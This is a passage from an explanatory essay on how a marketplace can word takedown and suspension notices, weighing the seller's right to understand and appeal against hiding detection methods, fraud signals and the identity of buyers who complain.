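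The risk depends on what the notice reveals. Listing 1 is a violation because of the capsules, so a seller who removes them from the listing and does not sell them has complied. The seller could instead relist them as "A-m-o-x", but they could easily think of that without the notice. The marketplace does have reason to hide how it finds such listings, for example a list of the misspellings it searches for. The seller doesn't need this list to understand or contest the decision.

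Fraud is more difficult, because the marketplace sees only signs of it. If a notice named all four signs in the camera listing, a fraudster could wait until the account was no longer new, raise the price and replace the copied photograph. Only the request for bank transfer would remain, and the estimated probability of fraud would fall from 86% to 5%, although the seller would be just as dishonest.

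The marketplace could instead name one sign that an honest seller can answer: "Your photograph also appears on another site. This and other signs suggest that you may not have the camera. Please send us a photograph of it beside today's date." The phrase "and other signs" is necessary because the copied photograph alone would be weak evidence. The seller can't rebut signs the notice doesn't name, so the reviewer who handles the appeal needs to see all four. A lender could not do this, because Regulation B does not allow it to omit a principal reason.

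Detail can also expose the person who complained. Suppose a seller threatens to visit a buyer's home, and the buyer reports the message. If the notice quotes the message and gives the time, the seller will know who complained. Removing the buyer's name does not help if the seller sent the threat to only one person. Listing 1 does not have this problem, since the facts are in the listing and the notice need not mention a report.

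| Reason for the action | What the notice can leave out | What it has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of amoxicillin | How the marketplace found the listing, and whether anyone reported it | The clause, the capsules, and the fact that the drug needs a prescription |
| Suspected fraud | The weight of each sign, and the signs that are easy to hide | The clause, a fact the seller can answer, and why it suggests fraud |
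| Threat to a buyer | The complainant's name, the exact words and the time | The clause, and the kind of threat |

In the last case, "You threatened to visit someone's home, and our rule against threats covers this" is less detailed than a quotation but still states a fact about what the seller did. It would not fit a seller who had threatened to publish a buyer's photographs, whereas "We do not allow threats" would fit both. A marketplace can use this comparison to decide how much detail to remove. If the notice would suit every other case under the same clause, it only restates the rule.

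Sometimes even naming the kind of threat would identify the buyer. The marketplace then has to choose between letting the seller answer and keeping the buyer safe, and it may reasonably choose the buyer's safety. It can reduce the harm to the seller by having someone who did not make the original decision review the complete message and check how the rule applies, since the seller cannot.
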